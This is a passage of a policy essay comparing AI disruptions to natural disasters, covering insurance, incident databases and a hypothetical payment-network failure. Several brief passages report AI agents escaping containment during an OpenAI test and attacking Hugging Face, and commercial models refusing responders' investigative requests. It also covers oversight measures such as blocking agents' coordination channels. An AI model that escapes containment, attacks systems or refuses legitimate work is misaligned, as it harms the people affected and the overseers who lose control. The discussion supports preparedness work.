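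Even swarms without hostile aims will adapt if a way round a quota gets them better results. This adaptation undermines defences that planners size to past events, makes average levels of protection nearly meaningless, and makes it unwise to publish every detail of an emergency plan. Measures that work whatever the agents do remain useful, such as offline copies of records and staff who have practised using them. Planners should also adopt the security industry's practice of paying friendly attackers to find the weak point first.

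**AI disruptions spread regardless of distance.** When Hurricane Sandy cut off electricity along the US East Coast in 2012, repair crews came from as far away as California, which could spare them because the storm hadn't reached it. A flaw in a popular AI model could disrupt New York and California in the same minute, leaving neither able to help the other. A backup centre 500 miles away would fail too if it ran the same software. Planners can still arrange outside help if they choose partners that don't share their suppliers. For a hospital, the best partner may be another hospital across the street that uses a different model.

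AI disruptions may also give less warning than floods or cyclones. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, report forecasts up to seven days ahead for river floods and 15 days for cyclones. An AI failure could cross networks in minutes, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, and would probably look at first like an ordinary outage. That would leave no time for evacuation or other measures that take days. Earthquakes are a closer comparison. Japan's earthquake warnings often come only seconds ahead, so the country relies on strong buildings and on trains that brake automatically. The five-second trading pause at the Chicago exchange in 2010 was a similar automatic safeguard.

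It may also be hard to say where and when an AI disruption happened. For a natural disaster, a governor declares an emergency in particular counties from a particular day. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that AI disruptions may arrive as a cascade of different harms spreading through society. Help that depends on a declared area would then come late or miss people. Help would still work if it started when a specific service failed, such as when a hospital lost its records or people in a town couldn't make payments.

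**AI disruptions may strike the responders' own tools.** Storms do this too, as when Hurricane Katrina knocked out much of New Orleans's emergency radio network. But a storm damages what is in its path, while agents can reach a distant supplier that many responders share. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) reports that FEMA, the US disaster agency, decided to move its crisis management system to a supplier's cloud service. Rebuilding parts of the old system would have cost $16 million to $25 million and taken two to three years.

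Coordinating through one shared system is probably sensible for hurricanes, since a distant data centre stays dry. It is riskier against AI agents, because a single break-in at the supplier could affect every agency that uses the system. Responders who depend on AI may also find that it refuses their requests, as commercial models did in July when Hugging Face tried to use them in an investigation. The shared system is therefore the part of disaster practice most likely to fail against agents. Radios, printed telephone lists and regular exercises would still work, and emergency managers already know how to use them.

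**AI disruptions may grow each year** because the agents will change, while the faults under Tokyo will stay much the same. If the worst plausible damage doubled every year, a defence built to withstand ten times today's worst would last a little over three years. A system that took three years to build would lose most of that margin before it opened. Nobody knows whether damage will grow that fast, and defenders are improving too. Even so, it would be a mistake to build a defence to a standard based on past events and then leave it unchanged for decades. Flood engineers are already abandoning this practice because of climate change. It will still be useful to study each event and revise the plan afterwards, but the revisions will need to come every few months instead of every few years.

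### When someone is to blame

Disaster plans also depend on assumptions about how people will behave afterwards. In 1973 the Yale sociologist Kai Erikson visited mining towns in West Virginia where a coal-waste dam had burst the year before, killing more than 100 people. The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble* describes that visit and his later work in communities hit by a mercury spill, a petrol leak and the accident at Three Mile Island. Erikson concluded that people tend to accept a natural disaster as bad luck, but that a technological disaster provokes "outrage rather than acceptance or resignation", because people feel that it ought not to have happened and that someone is at fault.

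In *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order*, Freudenburg (1997) argued that technological disasters do more social damage than natural ones. After a flood, officials and volunteers usually come to help. After a chemical spill, the company's lawyers try to limit what it owes, and their efforts often shift blame to the victims, divide the community and delay recovery. Freudenburg called the result a corrosive community. Contamination makes this worse because people often can't see it or be sure it has ended. People also lose trust in institutions that failed in their duty, a failure Freudenburg called recreancy.

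Much of the evidence comes from Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. A sociologist who studied the fishing town of Cordova says in *a human disaster*, an interview by Yeoman (2010), that people usually stop blaming God within a week of a natural disaster and start rebuilding. After the spill there was a responsible party and never an "all-clear". Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004), in *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, found that taking part in the lawsuit, and the stress of it, were major sources of psychological strain and of the feeling that the community had suffered. They concluded that litigation prevents timely recovery and suggested alternatives. The effects of the lawsuit are hard to separate completely from those of the spill, because people who sue have often lost more to begin with.

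The contrast is also less sharp than Erikson and Freudenburg made it. Gunter, Aronoff and Joel (1999), in *Toxic Contamination and Communities*, criticised the standard account of technological disasters for treating local conflict as all but inevitable. The American Scholar uses the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 to show how far natural and technological disasters have merged. Dry winds and a warming climate both helped spread the fires, and investigators suspect that an arsonist started one and a power line started another. Angry residents mostly blamed mayors and fire chiefs, who were easier to identify than the many companies and lawmakers responsible for the conditions.

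Some AI disruptions would leave little bitterness. If payments stop for four hours and then work again, everyone can see that the trouble is over. But if agents had access to a hospital's records for a week, the disruption would be much more like a chemical spill, because doctors wouldn't know which allergy entries the agents might have changed, and nobody could promise them that the danger had passed. *Theorizing disaster communitas* adds that the causes of technological disasters can be hard to trace, which makes legal settlement difficult. Investigators were already slow to trace several of the 2026 incidents.

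Planners therefore shouldn't count on the same cooperation after an AI disruption that follows a flood. Lawyers will advise the companies with the most useful logs to say little. Compensating victims before anyone has determined who was at fault would probably help, as long as someone does determine it. Dropping the question of fault to avoid conflict probably wouldn't work, since much of people's anger comes from the sense that someone is escaping blame.

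### Epidemics, industrial accidents and organised crime

An epidemic is a better comparison for some disruptions, because its harm spreads by contact and can change as it spreads. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes the worm that Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released in November 1988. Within a day it copied itself to about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Some institutions in effect quarantined themselves by disconnecting for days, and the crisis led to the first computer emergency response team.

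The mathematics of epidemics would also be useful for disruptions that spread from agent to agent. If each affected agent passes a harmful message to R others, the spread dies out once defenders block more than 1 − 1/R of the transmissions. This threshold is 50% when R is 2 and 90% when R is 10. But the swarms that overload the mapping service don't infect one another, so quarantining one of them would barely reduce the load. The epidemic analogy is also hardly an alternative to the natural disaster analogy, because Pouresmaeil and colleagues, like many others, count epidemics as natural disasters.

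Industrial accidents are the best comparison for disruptions from a developer's own tests. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as an industrial accident, using Perrow's term "normal accident". A chemical plant has an owner, inspectors can visit it, and investigators can order changes after an explosion. Engineers can also remove a danger entirely, for instance by making a toxic ingredient as they need it instead of storing tonnes of it. The same approach would work well for a laboratory that tests hacking agents, but less well for a clash between rival swarms, where every company's own equipment may be in order. As Bariach and Law argue, safety in such a clash depends on the environment the agents share, and no single owner is responsible for that environment.

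Organised crime is a good comparison for the hacker who used Cairn to attack more than 100 companies. Criminals study defences and come back, and police respond by following the money and arresting people. Agents don't fear prison, but the people who deploy them do, and somebody has to pay for the computing power, which gives police a payment to trace. The think tank RAND draws lessons for AI from the related field of civil defence and from American preparations for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The comparison with crime fails when nobody meant any harm. Most of the delivery companies in the mapping example, for instance, have done nothing that a court would punish.

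None of these models covers every disruption, and which one applies matters a lot for prevention but much less to the people affected. A hospital that has lost its records needs to keep treating patients whether the cause was a storm, a thief or two AI swarms interfering with each other. In the first hour it probably won't know which, so its plan has to work for all of them. Perrow treated natural, industrial and terrorist disasters together in a later book, *The Next Catastrophe*, and according to a review in American Scientist (2008) he named concentration as one of the roots of America's vulnerability to all three. A country that relies on a few AI suppliers has the same weakness. The comparison with natural disasters is therefore a better guide for hospitals, banks and towns, which have to cope with disruptions, than for developers, who have to prevent them.

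### Whether the comparison makes preventable harm seem normal

Calling AI disruptions a recurring hazard could lead people to tolerate harm that somebody ought to prevent, which is in developers' interest. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, expects many rogue AIs within a few years and calls a strategy of pure containment or alignment "a kind of wishful thinking", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026). He guesses that the outcome will be much less catastrophic than people predict. The article's counterargument is that agents that took over payment systems or electricity grids would have a great deal of power over people.

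Achiam may be right that containment will sometimes fail, but the claim is awkward coming from a company whose own agents had recently escaped during a test it could have monitored better. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* notes that technology companies already use the word "resilience" in publicity and in arguments against regulation. It also describes the objection that such talk makes AI seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust.

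The history of car safety gives the objection some support. For decades Americans treated road deaths as a normal part of driving. They counted the deaths, bought insurance and sent ambulances, while car makers mostly blamed drivers. In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the design of the cars, and Congress ordered federal safety standards the following year. *Unsafe at any AUC* takes its title from Nader's. The death rate per mile has since fallen by about three quarters, though better roads and medicine deserve some of the credit. So a society can prepare for a hazard for a long time without asking the people who make it to reduce it. A large disaster won't necessarily change this. Maharaj has met people who almost hope for one, to make others take AI seriously, but doubts it would work after seeing how the world has responded to climate disasters.

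Still, expecting harm doesn't have to mean accepting it; police expect burglaries every year and still arrest burglars. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) describes response and recovery as the small, visible part of emergency management, because agencies such as FEMA first try to prevent or soften disasters and then prepare for those they can't reasonably prevent. Refusing to prepare for AI disruptions in order to keep pressure on developers would mostly hurt the patients and customers who had no say in that decision.

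The objection therefore applies to preparation that replaces prevention. Governments could check for this after each disruption by asking what the developers and deployers changed, as well as what the victims changed. If the mapping service failed every month and the only change was that ambulances carried better maps, people would be treating the swarms like the weather, as something nobody can prevent.

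## Estimating and insuring the losses

Seismologists can estimate how many big earthquakes to expect under Tokyo in a century, even though nobody can predict the date of the next one. Premise 4, that the damage from competing swarms is regular enough to plan for, requires that the frequency of AI disruptions can be estimated in a similar way.

### How often to expect a disruption

Flood engineers describe a flood by its return period, the average time between floods at least that large. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so a family that lives for 30 years in the area it would cover has about a 26% chance of seeing one.

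The usual basis for such figures is the Poisson model. It assumes that events arrive at a steady average rate, and that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

We can derive this by dividing the T years into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λT/n of containing an event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get shorter.

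Suppose a country suffers serious AI disruptions at a steady rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. Over three years it should expect 0.6 disruptions, with a 45% chance of at least one. If the rate instead starts at 0.2 and grows continuously, doubling each year, the expected number over three years is 0.2 × (2³ − 1)/ln 2, or about 2.0, and the chance of at least one is 87%. By the end of the third year, the return period has fallen from five years to under eight months.

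A planner can't tell from a short record which of these cases applies. Even if serious disruptions happened once a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

The assumption that disruptions are independent is also doubtful. Swarms that run on the same model may fail in the same week, and a hacker who finds one useful flaw will try it elsewhere. The estimated yearly average could then be right even if most years had no disruptions and a few had many. Seismologists have learned to model aftershocks, which also cluster, but they had data from thousands of earthquakes.

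### When a few events do most of the damage

The size of a disruption is harder to estimate than its frequency. Losses have a heavy tail when rare, enormous events account for much of the total. Suppose that of every 1,000 disruptions, 900 cost $1 million each, 90 cost $10 million each, nine cost $100 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is $3.7 million, and the largest event causes more than a quarter of the losses.

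An insurer that has seen only 50 of these disruptions has about a 60% chance of never having seen one that cost $100 million or more. In that case, the average loss in its records would probably be about $1.8 million, half the true figure, and it couldn't detect the error. If losses ten times larger continued to be a tenth as common, each further tenfold step would add another $0.9 million to the true average.

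*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that losses from AI agents may be heading this way. It estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

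Trout works for a firm that insures AI, and by the report's own account, its data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the 80% fall is accurate, it is better news for someone deciding whether to use an agent than for a planner, because total incidents still quadrupled in two years.

### A loss that can happen only once

If there is a 1% chance each year of a disruption from which society can't recover, the chance of going a century without one is about 37%.

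It would be misleading to call an irreversible loss a 100-year event. A town can prepare for a 100-year flood by setting aside 1% of the cost each year, and over several centuries the fund will roughly break even. After an irreversible loss, there is no later period in which to recover the money, and perhaps nobody to compensate. The historical record doesn't help in estimating the probability either, because anyone able to consult it lives in a world where the loss hasn't happened, however likely it was.

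The chance of never suffering an irreversible loss depends on how fast the yearly risk falls. If the risk stays at 1% a year, that chance is zero. If the risk starts at 1% but shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance is about 82%. A government worried about irreversible disruptions should therefore spend its money on reducing their probability, since a recovery fund would be useless against them.

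### What the incident databases count

Researchers who want to know how often AI causes harm mostly rely on two public collections. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports that people submit and groups them by incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that does much the same automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.

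Both collections therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the press prefers surprising or controversial stories, that people submit only a very small fraction of these to the AI Incident Database, and that nearly all the submissions are in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. The databases also miss gradual harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

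The OECD monitor can list one event more than once. It has an entry for the attack on Hugging Face called *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, and another, apparently from after OpenAI's later disclosures, called *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*. AI wrote the explanations in both. The first explanation classifies the attack as "disruption of critical infrastructure", which overstates a break-in at a site for sharing models.

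One database entry can also cover many harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described two cases, but the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of them summarised harm to many users. The increase was therefore sixfold if one counts entries, but more than five-thousandfold if one counts cases.

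Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes together three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get reported

Suppose that in one year the number of agents triples, the number of harmful events per agent halves, and the share of those events that journalists report doubles. Reports would triple, but harmful events would rise by only 50%.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends, since a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. This advice is sensible for most years but less useful for 2026, when much of the autumn's rise in reports probably came from people searching for earlier misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents.

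Compulsory reporting would help, but it is rare. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, there were legal duties to report AI incidents only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, and none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Even an honest deployer may not notice a failure to report, because Trout and colleagues observe that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results instead of crashing.

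### What 272 experts expect

When data are this poor, analysts often turn to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025.

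The experts considered 24 risks, and each estimated the severity of the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They scored each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

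One of the 24, "multi-agent risks", is close to the scenario of competing swarms. It covers conflict and collusion between agents, and the cascades that can follow from how agents are connected. Of the experts, 109 claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. But even with precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Five risks stayed above 10%, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so the panel's figure for a multi-agent catastrophe with precautions is between 5% and 10%. Spread evenly over five years, 5% is about 1% a year.

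There are good reasons to think this is too high. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes tend to put a few in each, which may be why even exposure to toxic content received a 5% chance of catastrophe. The figures are also averages, so a few alarmed experts can raise them a lot. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 45%, the average is 5.4%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. But the study ended before the incidents of 2026, which might well have raised the estimates.

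The experts' comments are in some ways more informative than their numbers. One expert called multi-agent systems "a catalyst of other risks". If that is right, a planner can't add the risk from competing swarms to the risk from cyberattacks, because some disasters would be counted twice.

Rough estimates like these can still justify cheap preparation. Suppose the yearly chance of a $100 billion disruption is between 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss is then between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and a measure that halved it would save between $50 million and $500 million a year. A measure costing $20 million a year would be worth the money anywhere in that range, but the estimate is too rough to show whether one costing $200 million would be. Premise 4 is therefore true enough for stored maps and paper records, but doubtful for anything expensive.

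### What insurers need

Insurance is a harder test of premise 4, because insurers lose their own money when their estimates are wrong. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for a risk to be insurable. Losses should happen by chance, insurers should be able to estimate their probability and size, and one customer's loss should be independent of another's. The largest possible loss should have a limit, the premium should be acceptable to both insurer and customer, and customers shouldn't be able to profit from deliberate or careless acts.

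Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, and competing swarms strain this condition the most. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to a faulty agent. It should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130 million, so an insurer that collects a little more than that can cover its claims almost every year. If all the customers' agents run on one model and fail together one year in a hundred, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the agents fail.

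Real customers fall between these cases, though Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (cited by Leung and colleagues).

Insurers also need to trace each loss to a policy. When 34 delivery companies overload the mapping service, each sends only 30 extra requests a second, too few to cause the outage alone. An insurer that paid a claim for a late ambulance would have 34 companies to pursue, none of whose agents had malfunctioned. Ordinary cyber policies make this harder. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cover a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, but an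 agent can do damage with access its deployer deliberately gave it.

### Exclusions and new policies

For years most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered losses involving it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, this is ending. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any trained system that can produce text, images or code, which includes nearly every AI agent in use.

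AI exclusions are optional, but *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cites a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, who believes that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without realising. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI, so this is partly a sales pitch. Claims Journal reports that most cyber insurers are instead clarifying how their existing wording applies to agents, though some are discussing an exclusion for failures that hit many organisations at once.

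A few insurers sell cover for AI. The German company Munich Re has insured customers since 2018 against models that perform worse than promised, and the start-up Armilla has offered broader liability cover since 2025. But Trout and colleagues find that insurers cap such policies at tens of millions of dollars and exclude large outages at model suppliers.

This is a reasonable way to run an insurance company, but the market then covers losses from one firm's bad agent and excludes losses from thousands of agents failing together, which is the case that matters for competing swarms.

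### Modelling a catastrophe nobody has seen

Hurricane insurers faced a similar problem and partly solved it with catastrophe models. A modeller simulates tens of thousands of years of storms, runs each storm over a map of insured buildings, and adds up the damage. The insurer then decides how much money to hold based on the loss exceeded in only one simulated year in a hundred.

Cyber insurers have copied the method. They map which customers depend on which cloud companies and software, then simulate an outage or an attack. In one such scenario, published in 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge estimated that an attack on a major payment system would cost the world economy between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, depending on its severity. Cyber modellers have far fewer real catastrophes to check their simulations against than hurricane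 modellers do, and AI modellers have almost none.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build such models for AI agents, beginning with a record of how many agents rely on the same developers, cloud companies and tools, which nobody tracks systematically. They also guess that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on the failures that emerge when many agents interact.

Nuclear power gives some reason to think insurers can estimate the risks of a new technology. Early on, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had been roughly right. Trout and colleagues credit this partly to the insurers' own engineers and thorough plant inspections.

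But a reactor changes little from year to year, whereas the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, by Trout and colleagues' own account. A model built a year ago would therefore describe agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. So the nuclear example is a better argument for inspecting agents constantly than for trusting any particular estimate.

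### How insurance affects care

Even a well-priced policy can increase the damage if customers take less care because the insurer will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company's agents have a 3% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss that the company would have to pay. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1%, which lowers the average loss by $200,000 a year, so an uninsured company should buy it. A company with full insurance at a fixed price gains nothing from the safeguard and probably won't buy it.

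Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay part of each loss. In this example, if the company pays the first $2 million, the safeguard is worth only $40,000 a year to it, which is less than the safeguard costs. The company's share would have to exceed $5 million to make the safeguard worth buying. The insurer would do better to check that the safeguard is in place and take $150,000 off the premium, which leaves both $50,000 better off.

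To do that, the insurer has to see what the agents are doing. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. This is a promising way to address moral hazard at a single company. It would do less to prevent clashes between swarms, because someone monitoring any one of the 34 delivery companies would see only a swarm requesting slightly more maps than usual. And if thousands of companies let the same monitor block their agents, a fault in the monitor could stop all of those agents.

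Refusing to insure deployers also discourages carelessness, but only if they would have to pay for the damage. If the loss falls on strangers who can't sue, deployers have little reason to take care with or without insurance, so the effect of refusing cover depends heavily on the liability rules.

### Three public backstops

When private insurers withdraw from a risk, governments sometimes take over part of it. The United States has done so for floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents, with very different effects on how careful people are:

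| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays for the largest losses | Main check on carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood insurance (1968) | The federal programme, after the owner's share | Taxpayers, through loans to the programme | Local building rules |
| Terrorism insurance (2002) | Private insurers, up to a large deductible | Mostly taxpayers, up to a total of $100 billion a year | The insurers' own share of the loss |
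| Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power (1957) | The operator's private insurer | All reactor operators together, up to about $16 billion | Operators pay for one another's accidents |

The flood programme has the worst record on moral hazard. It requires towns to enforce building rules in flood zones, which helps. But for decades it charged the owners of many older houses far less than their risk justified and kept insuring homes that had flooded several times, so owners often rebuilt in the same place. The programme owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, even though Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. In 2021 it began to match prices more closely to risk, but the law limits how fast most premiums can rise. An AI scheme that held premiums down to help small businesses would have the same weakness, since the cheapest policies would go to deployers whose agents did the most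 damage.

Under the terrorism scheme, insurers must offer cover, and the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. This free protection creates little moral hazard because landlords have hardly any influence over terrorists. It would create much more for AI, because developers and deployers have far more influence over their agents. The scheme also wouldn't cover an accidental clash between swarms, because the government must first certify that the loss came from an act of terrorism.

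The nuclear scheme is the most promising model. Each operator buys as much private insurance as the law requires. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A badly run plant is therefore a financial threat to its competitors. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gives discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents have since declined sharply. However, the scheme caps liability at about $16 billion, so operators have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that. The Fukushima accident of 2011 cost many times that amount.

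Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers could form a similar mutual. Each would then have a financial reason to check whether its rivals investigate alarms properly, which OpenAI failed to do in June. But the mutual would have no way to bill people who run downloaded models, because they don't need a licence as reactor operators do. A young AI company might also go bankrupt before it paid its share, so members should pay at least part of it in advance.

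Governments would benefit from settling such terms before they need them. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism and major building projects stalled. Congress took 14 months to agree on a scheme, and by then it could not demand payment for the protection it gave.

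## Preparing for an AI disruption, containing it and recovering from it

Premise 5 is that the methods of disaster management reduce the damage from AI disruptions at acceptable cost. Since the late 1970s, American emergency managers have divided those methods into four phases. Mitigation is work done long before a disaster to make it less likely or less harmful, such as strengthening bridges. Preparedness means having supplies and practised staff ready. Response is action during the disaster, and recovery is the repair work afterwards.

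Cybersecurity teams follow a similar cycle. A manager from Amazon's cloud business wrote for a May workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans (NIST, 2026). One way to test premise 5 is to invent a disruption and ask what people would do about it in each phase.

### A payment network fails for four days

Suppose a country's shops send all their card payments over one network. It can handle 3,000 requests a second and gets about 2,000 on a busy afternoon. Six payment firms connect the shops to it, and their AI agents compete to get payments through first. When an answer takes more than a few seconds, an agent retries by another route, up to four times. The banks' own agents freeze a card when they detect signs of theft.

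On the Thursday before a long weekend, a software update slows the network for ten minutes. The firms' agents start retrying their requests, and the load climbs towards 10,000 requests a second. The update finishes, but the network stays overloaded because it is still answering requests that the agents have already given up on and replaced. Some payments go through three times. The banks' agents treat three identical charges in a minute as theft and freeze the card. By evening they have frozen two million cards, and shoppers are trying their other cards.

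Software engineers call a failure "metastable" when it continues after its trigger is gone, and retries are a common cause. Here the payment firms want speed and the banks want to avoid fraud, and together their agents stop most of the country's card payments until Monday, even though no agent malfunctions and there is no attack.

### Mitigation

The best remedy is a limit on retries, which the operator could have set years earlier. If each firm may retry at most one payment in ten, the load can't exceed 2,200, and the network recovers within minutes of the update. As with the mapping service, no firm would limit itself alone, so the operator has to impose the rule on all six. The rule costs almost nothing, so premise 5 is easily true here, provided somebody thinks of the rule in time.

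Planners who can't foresee the exact failure can still limit how far it spreads. Maharaj recommends AI-free safe zones, both physical and online. A country might, for example, keep agents away from the link between its central bank and its largest banks, so that wages and hospital bills could still be paid. Maharaj also recommends multiple redundancy, which could mean a second payment network. That would help only if the load on it stayed separate, because it would soon fail too if the six firms' agents sent their retries there.

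An AI-free zone gets more expensive to maintain as agents become cheaper than people. A hospital or bank could instead use agents but practise working without them one day each quarter. It would work less efficiently on about 1% of days, which most managers could probably accept.

Official American advice deals mainly with individual agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mostly for organisations that train or test advanced agents ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). It recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires and blocking channels through which agents might coordinate without permission. These measures would have been very useful against the attack on Hugging Face, but they would have done little to protect the payment network,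 because the six firms' agents used only the access their jobs required.

### Preparedness

Shops need another way to take payment during a disruption. Cash works, but it would soon run out. If 10,000 cash machines hold €60,000 each, they can give ten million people only €60 apiece. Sweden, where few people carry cash, has prepared another fallback. Its central bank set a target that by July 2026 people should be able to buy essentials such as food and medicine by card during a communications failure lasting up to a week. The shop's terminal stores the payment and sends it later, so someone has to bear the risk that the customer's account is empty.

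Whether such a fallback is worth its price depends on how often the network fails. Suppose it costs €30 million to install, and a four-day failure costs the country €600 million in lost sales. If such a failure happens once in 20 years, the expected loss is €30 million a year, and a fallback that prevented half of that loss would pay for itself in two years. If it happens once in 200 years, the fallback would take 20 years to pay for itself, and the terminals would be obsolete by then.

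Credit is easier to extend where people trust one another. In 1970 a labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months, and people went on paying with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Pubs and small shops accepted the cheques because the people running them knew their customers. A supermarket with self-service tills would find it harder to give credit this way, though it could do so for customers with loyalty cards.

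A hospital can treat patients for four days without taking card payments. It is more likely to have trouble getting supplies from companies that ship only after they are paid. In February 2024, hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, and its parent company lent hospitals and doctors about $9 billion to keep them operating. An agreement with suppliers to deliver a week's goods on credit would prevent much of the trouble with supplies and cost very little.

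Responders also need a way to reach one another that doesn't depend on the failing system. People learned this from the Morris worm of 1988. Universities that disconnected to stop the worm also cut themselves off from emailed instructions for removing it. A friend of the worm's creator posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the disrupted network delayed the message for more than a day. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, who helped analyze the worm at MIT, described how hard it was to know whom to call at another university in the middle of the night, and to prove to a stranger that a fix was genuine. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University that people could call.

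Maharaj's "human back channels" would serve the same purpose. For the payment network, the central bank could keep a printed list of night-time phone numbers for the six firms and the largest banks. AI can now imitate a colleague's voice, so the people on the list should agree to hang up and call back before acting on any instruction.

Maharaj adds that these measures can work at several scales, from a household to a country, and carry little risk of their own. That is an advantage over some technical AI safety research, which Maharaj thinks can also make AI more capable. The list comes from a short talk and doesn't include costs, but much of it is cheap enough that this hardly matters.

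### Response

On Thursday the operator notices the overload within minutes, because it is getting five requests for every purchase instead of one, and suspects an attack. Each payment firm can see only its own retries and that the network isn't responding. The operator finds the real cause on Friday afternoon, after persuading all six firms to hand over their logs.

A warning system could be faster if it tracked symptoms instead of causes. An alarm could sound whenever requests reach twice the number of purchases, even if nobody knew why. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, suggests that third parties monitor AI systems from outside in roughly this way, as financial regulators monitor a market before they inspect any one firm. It considers such monitoring insufficient but more realistic for now than full access.

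Someone then has to declare an emergency, and in most countries it isn't clear who. In the example, the central bank, the finance ministry and the cybersecurity agency spend Friday discussing whether the failure is a technical fault, a crime or an AI problem. Chatham House proposes emergency powers that start automatically when conditions set by governments in advance are met. A government could then quickly demand data and impose temporary restrictions, and courts would guard against misuse. If the condition had been two hours with fewer than half of card payments succeeding, the central bank could have acted on Thursday evening.

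Automatic powers will sometimes take effect when they shouldn't. If the central bank took the agents off the payment network by mistake, payments in shops would be slightly slower for an afternoon, so a sensitive trigger makes sense there. A power to cut off a hospital's electricity would need a trigger that is much harder to set off.

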